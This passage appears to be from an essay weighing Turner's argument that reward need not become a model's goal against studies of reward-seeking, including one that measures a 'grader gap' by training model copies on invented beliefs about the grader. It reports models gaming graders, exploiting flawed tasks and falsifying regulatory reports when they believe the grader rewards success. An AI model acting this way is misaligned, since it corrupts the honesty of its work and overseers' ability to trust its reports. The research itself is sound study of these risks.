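The self-grading results fit Turner's argument well. Those models had to write a grade in every round, so they were bound to try high ones, and training made high grades more common. They didn't need any idea of reward. Anthropic's experiment fits too, since its models practised easier cheating before any tampering.

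MoneyWorld is harder to classify. Training didn't make the models depend on the panel when it added no useful information, as Turner's account predicts. But when the panel showed what paid, the trained models looked up the payoff and pursued it in unfamiliar jobs. Turner's account can explain this too, because reading the panel was one of the computations that earned reward. Still, the resulting model behaves much like one that seeks reward, at least while the panel is visible. An agent trained to manage money with a live profit figure in view may well behave the same way.

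The strongest evidence against the reassuring reading of Turner is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. The researchers tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the program or model that scores their work. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that the grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about this and answers 4.

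A model might be suspicious of such a hint, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and the developer would have a gap of about zero.

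Højmark and colleagues measured this at several points during the training of an OpenAI o3 model that had received no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, but showed no similar growth when the experiment set the developer, the user and an invented EU law against each other without the grader. As a check, they applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. On one coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

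In one of their tests, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Late in training, how honestly it behaved depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded success or honesty. Earlier in training, that belief had made little difference. Falsifying the reports is an example of changing the record, though again the record wasn't a balance.

These results count against any general claim that trained models don't seek reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* notes that the findings fit both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as influence after training. The second would be far more worrying, but the two can't be told apart with current measurements.

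A model that exploits flawed tasks isn't necessarily pursuing reward. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can exploit tasks by habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about how it will be graded. Learning to exploit flawed tasks also doesn't always make a model badly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of such tasks and reported reward hacking without egregious misalignment.

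Turner seems right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, and that what an agent learns depends on what it did during training. But the prediction that heavily trained models won't care about reward now looks too confident. A model that cares about its grader still isn't a balance maximiser, though. It would have reason to forge a ledger entry if it thought the grader read only the ledger, but reason to leave the ledger alone if it thought the grader compared it with the bank's assets.
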